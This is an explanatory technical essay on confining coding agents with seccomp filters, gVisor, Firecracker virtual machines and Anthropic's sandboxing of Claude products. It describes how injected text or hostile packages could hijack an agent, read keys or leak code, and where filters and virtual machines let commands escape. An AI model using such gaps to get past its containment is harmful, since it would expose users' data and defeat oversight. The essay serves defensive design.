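Suppose Ana's agent runs `clang-format`, which reads a C or C++ file, reformats it and writes the result. It is a compiled program with a narrow job, so it should suit this method well.

The `diff` command from busybox, a compact set of standard Linux tools, gives a rough idea of how long the list for `clang-format` might be, because both programs read text files and print text. Canella and colleagues' tool analysed the compiled `diff` program and allowed it 36 calls, 16 of which it used in their tests. `clang-format` is much larger and would need more calls. Somebody would also have to repeat the analysis whenever `clang-format` or one of its libraries changed, although this usually takes only seconds or minutes.

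The filter could block `socket` and `execve`. If a malformed source file exploited a bug in the formatter, the attacker's code could not open a connection or start another program. The filter would have to be installed from inside the formatter, as sysfilter does, because a filter installed earlier would block the `execve` call that starts the formatter.

The filter would still have to allow `openat`, so the attacker's code could read Ana's private key unless a file rule prevented it.

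Many formatters are harder to confine. Black is written mainly in Python and Prettier in JavaScript, so a list for either has to include the system calls its interpreter makes. Developers also often start a formatter with a command such as `npm run format`, which runs npm and a shell first, so a filter on the whole command has to allow their system calls too.

### Git and a package build

Git is also a compiled program, but it starts other programs. Canella and colleagues derived a list of 82 system calls for git from its source code and a list of 85 from the compiled program. Git used 42 calls in their tests. They couldn't block `execve` because `git log` and `git diff` can pass their output to a pager, a separate program that shows text one screen at a time.

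Both commands failed at first because they start another program, which inherits git's filter and then makes a call that git's list doesn't include. The researchers had to trace the commands and add the missing calls. Git was the only one of the 18 applications they tested that needed this.

Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis (2023), in *SysXCHG*, measured how much inheritance adds to the list for a shell. Bash needs 84 calls by itself, but its filter also has to cover every program it starts:

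| Task | Different programs that bash starts | Calls that bash's filter must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting text | 2 | 102 |
| Processing audio | 3 | 173 |
| Compiling software packages | 69 | 176 |

The number of programs matters less than which programs they are, since three audio tools add almost as much as 69 build tools.

The figure for compiling packages is better than the earlier evidence about whole Linux systems might suggest. Linux had 361 system calls at the time, so a filter for this task could block about half of them, far more than the agents' denylists do. A build server that repeats the same build with the same tools could use such a filter. But the researchers knew all 69 programs in advance, and Ana's agent may install a new one at any time.

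### Filters that change with each program

DeMarinis and colleagues offer two ways to handle a group of known programs. One gives all of them the combined list. The other starts with the combined list and removes calls each time a process starts a new program, so the compiler can have a shorter list than the shell. The shell's list stays long in both cases.

Someone has to specify which programs may start which others. The researchers' tool could identify the program being started in only about 30% of `execve` calls, because programs often compute the name at run time. They say the tool isn't suited to applications that run arbitrary scripts or programs, such as command-line interpreters. They also excluded tests that ran arbitrary external programs, so the 38,500 tests don't cover the main thing a shell does.

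Gaidis and colleagues changed the Linux kernel so that each compiled program can carry its own filter. When a process calls `execve`, the modified kernel replaces the old program's filter with the new one's. Bash can then keep its list of 84 calls while the compiler has a different one. A digital signature prevents an attacker from altering the filter in the file. Exchanging filters slowed compiling packages by 2.74%, or by 1.71% with a faster type of filter the researchers designed.

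Changing the filter at each `execve` removes the problem of inheritance, but it weakens the protection against a hostile command. Under an ordinary seccomp filter, a process can't regain a forbidden call by starting another program. If the filter changes with each program, a process with a short list can start Python and get Python's longer one.

The exchange is useful when an attacker takes over a benign program that can't start others. Both Canella et al. and DeMarinis et al. assume that the program they confine isn't malicious. An install script from a hostile package breaks that assumption from the start. A program the agent has just compiled also has no signed filter, so somebody would have to analyse and sign it before each run or let it use a general list.

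### A test runner

`pytest` shows where both methods of deriving a list fail. If Ana traces today's tests, the list covers only the system calls those tests make. If the agent later writes a test that starts a small web server, the filter will block `listen`. The agent will see a failed test, may mistake it for a bug in the project, and could change working code to fix it.

If she analyses compiled code instead, the tool examines the Python interpreter, because the tests are text files that the interpreter reads. Python has functions for starting programs, opening sockets, changing file permissions and much else. The tool can't determine which of these a future test will use, so it has to allow the system calls that any of them need. Python can also load compiled extensions while it runs. DeMarinis and colleagues' tool could identify the library being loaded in only about 37% of the calls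 that programs make to load libraries this way.

PHP, a language for websites, has the same difficulty. Lei and Shue's *Making (Only) the Right Calls* describes earlier filters for PHP applications as coarse because they allow every call the application might make anywhere. Their filter takes the application's current state into account. This approach seems more practical for a website whose code is fixed before visitors arrive than for tests that an agent is still writing.

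Other researchers shorten the list as a program runs. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (*Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*) do this for servers, which have distinct start-up and serving phases. Once the server is ready for requests, a stricter filter can block the calls that only start-up needed. *SYSPART* (2023) extends the idea to compiled programs without needing their source code.

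The filter can't restore a system call after removing it, so removing calls during a run works only if the program reaches a point after which it needs no new ones. A test run has no such point, because its last test may start a database that no earlier test used.

Confine relies on a similar regularity. By default, it monitors a container for 30 seconds to record which programs start, then analyses the code of each one. This suits a container that soon runs just one service, but a coding agent may have run only `ls` and `git status` by then.

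### Recent work on agents

A language model could propose a list for each command, but no one seems to have published an evaluation of seccomp lists written this way. A model might do well with a formatter, because it can draw on what formatters normally do. For a newly written test, it would have to predict the behaviour of every library the test uses. Letting the agent write its own lists also creates a security problem, because if it has mistaken planted text for part of its task, its list will include whatever calls the planted commands need.

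Two systems from 2026 start from higher-level rules instead. In *ClawLess*, a policy describes permissions such as reading or writing a file, and a monitor checks them when an agent makes a system call. *ClawLess* notes a "significant gap" between the policy and the calls, partly because one call can need different permissions depending on its arguments.

*Sandlock* (2026) divides enforcement among mechanisms that other agent sandboxes also use. Landlock enforces fixed rules about files and ports, seccomp handles calls that can be judged without further information, and a supervisor makes decisions that depend on runtime state. *Sandlock* argues that Linux already has the necessary mechanisms, and that the hard part is deciding which one should enforce each policy.

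### How gVisor answers system calls

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, takes over the kernel's side of the conversation. Its central component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that implements a large part of Linux's system-call interface. When a test inside gVisor opens a file, roughly the following happens:

1. The test calls `openat`.
2. gVisor intercepts the call, for example with seccomp's "trap" action, and passes it to the Sentry.
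3. The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of the sandbox's filesystem.
4. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, the Sentry can open it without asking the host for a file.
5. If the file belongs to the host, the Sentry uses a host descriptor. In some configurations, a separate helper process opens the file and supplies the descriptor.
6. The Sentry gives the test a descriptor that is valid inside the sandbox.

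Many other calls never need a matching request to the host, because the Sentry keeps its own process numbers, pipes and signal settings in memory.

The Sentry runs under a seccomp allowlist. gVisor's developers, like Chromium's, can write their list because it has to cover only one program whose source code they control. The Sentry makes the same small range of host calls even when the agent runs a new compiler or a test written a minute ago.

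A hostile program can attack the Sentry, just as a hostile page can attack a renderer. If it succeeds, the Sentry's filter still restricts which system calls it can use to exploit a bug in the host's kernel.

### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A virtual machine gives the shell its own complete kernel. The programs inside, called the guest, make their system calls to that kernel. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor gives the guest virtual devices such as a disk and a network card.

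Suppose the agent runs `git commit` in a virtual machine whose disk is a single large file on the host. Git creates `index.lock`, writes the new index to it and renames it, and the guest's kernel handles these calls. The guest's kernel then sends blocks of data to the monitor, which writes them to the disk file it already has open. The host's kernel handles the monitor's writes but receives no request to create or rename `index.lock`. Starting a compiler in the guest also doesn't start a compiler process on the host.

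Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon developed to run many small virtual machines on shared servers. It stays small by providing only a few simple devices, and it applies seccomp allowlists to its own threads. A thread that runs the guest's processor makes different system calls from one that receives management commands, so each kind has its own list.

The following comparison shows which program uses each set of system calls:

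| | Calls available to the shell's programs | What answers them | Filter facing the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent sandbox | Several hundred, minus any denylist | The host's kernel | The same denylist, if there is one |
| gVisor | Those that gVisor implements, which cover most ordinary software | The Sentry | The Sentry's allowlist |
| Virtual machine with Firecracker | All those in the guest's kernel, usually several hundred | The guest's kernel | Firecracker's allowlists |

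The allowlists for the Sentry and Firecracker typically have dozens of calls rather than hundreds. But as with the renderer, the count is only a rough guide to the kernel attack surface. A monitor uses `ioctl` to run the guest's processor, and the host code that handles those requests is complicated. A bug there could let a guest reach the host using only calls on the list.

### Anthropic's three products

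Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its main agent products, so its choices show what the extra layer costs in practice. According to Anthropic, they compare as follows:

| Product | Isolation | Start-up cost | Access to the user's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | None |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Very little | Wide reading, and writing in the project |
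| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine | Booting the machine | The folders that the user selects |

For claude.ai, Anthropic has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. One customer's code could use a kernel bug to reach another's data, so a barrier between that code and the shared kernel is especially valuable. The user also loses little, because the files exist only for the session and the code never needed the tools on the user's computer.

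Researchers who run model-written code against unit tests are in a similar position. According to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), some use gVisor or Docker, although sandboxing can add overhead.

Claude Code has to work in a developer's own project, with access to the shell and the network. Anthropic accepts a weaker barrier there partly because developers can read the commands they approve. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a complicated shell command is safe. These reasons concern the user's ability to supervise the agent more than the number of system calls. Anthropic also lists a virtual machine among the ways to isolate Claude Code.

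### Compatibility and speed

gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behaviour in its own code. A program may fail if it depends on a call, an option or a system file that gVisor doesn't support. Tsai and colleagues' estimate for Graphene shows how much software a few gaps can break, although gVisor covers far more of Linux than Graphene did.

A virtual machine runs a real Linux kernel, so Linux programs should mostly work as usual. But like a container, a Linux guest doesn't help someone build a Mac application. Many rented servers and automated build systems also don't let users start virtual machines.

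How much these sandboxes slow a program depends on the work. A compiler that spends most of its time calculating loses little speed, because calculation needs no system calls. `npm install` creates thousands of small files and makes many calls for each, so the delay from gVisor intercepting each call adds up. In a virtual machine, those calls can be fast if the files are on the guest's own disk. They are often slower in a folder shared with the host, because each operation has to go to the host and back.

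Start-up time matters most for short commands. An agent may run `git status` dozens of times in a session, and booting a machine each time would be impractical. The agent can keep one machine running instead, but that machine uses memory while idle, and one command can leave files or processes that affect the next.

### Access to the developer's tools

Like Windows Sandbox, a guest starts without the developer's compilers, settings and local services, so she has to set them up again there and keep both copies up to date.

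Anthropic met several of these problems with Cowork. At first the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now help the user even when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

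It also moved local MCP servers, programs that give the agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine had broken some of their dependencies, and some servers had to communicate with a database or another process on the host. These servers run like any other program the user has installed. If Claude uses one to change a database, the virtual machine doesn't limit the change, so the user or an administrator has to decide whether to trust the server.

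The barrier also prevents security software from inspecting the programs inside Cowork's virtual machine. Many companies install this software to detect attacks on employees' computers, but the whole virtual machine shows up in it as a single process. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Rules for what the guest shares

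If Ana shares `/home/ana/shop` with a virtual machine, the agent can edit or delete her real project. The monitor or a file-sharing helper sends the host an ordinary request to remove a file in the shared folder, and a system-call filter on that program has to allow such requests for the sharing to work.

Cowork therefore has file rules as well as a virtual machine. It can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Anthropic also warns that software on the host must follow symbolic links before checking whether a path is inside the shared folder, because a link inside the folder may lead outside it.

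Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the guest only a limited session token. If Ana's agent has to push commits over SSH, she could copy her key into the guest, but any command run there could read it. She could instead run `git push` herself on the host, or use a proxy that holds the credentials.

A virtual machine also needs network rules, because with an unrestricted connection it can send Ana's source code to any server. The leak from Cowork through Anthropic's own service happened inside a working virtual machine.

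Some of these rules depend on the guest's kernel. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork and says that two would survive if a command gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The guest enforces the other four. A bug in the guest's kernel could let a command escape some limits without reaching the host, so a denylist inside the guest still has some value.

Git hooks in a shared folder run on the host when Ana commits from the host, so she still needs to protect `.git` from writes, just as she would without a virtual machine. She could give the guest a separate copy of the repository and bring its changes back as a patch, but she would still have to review the patch before running the code.
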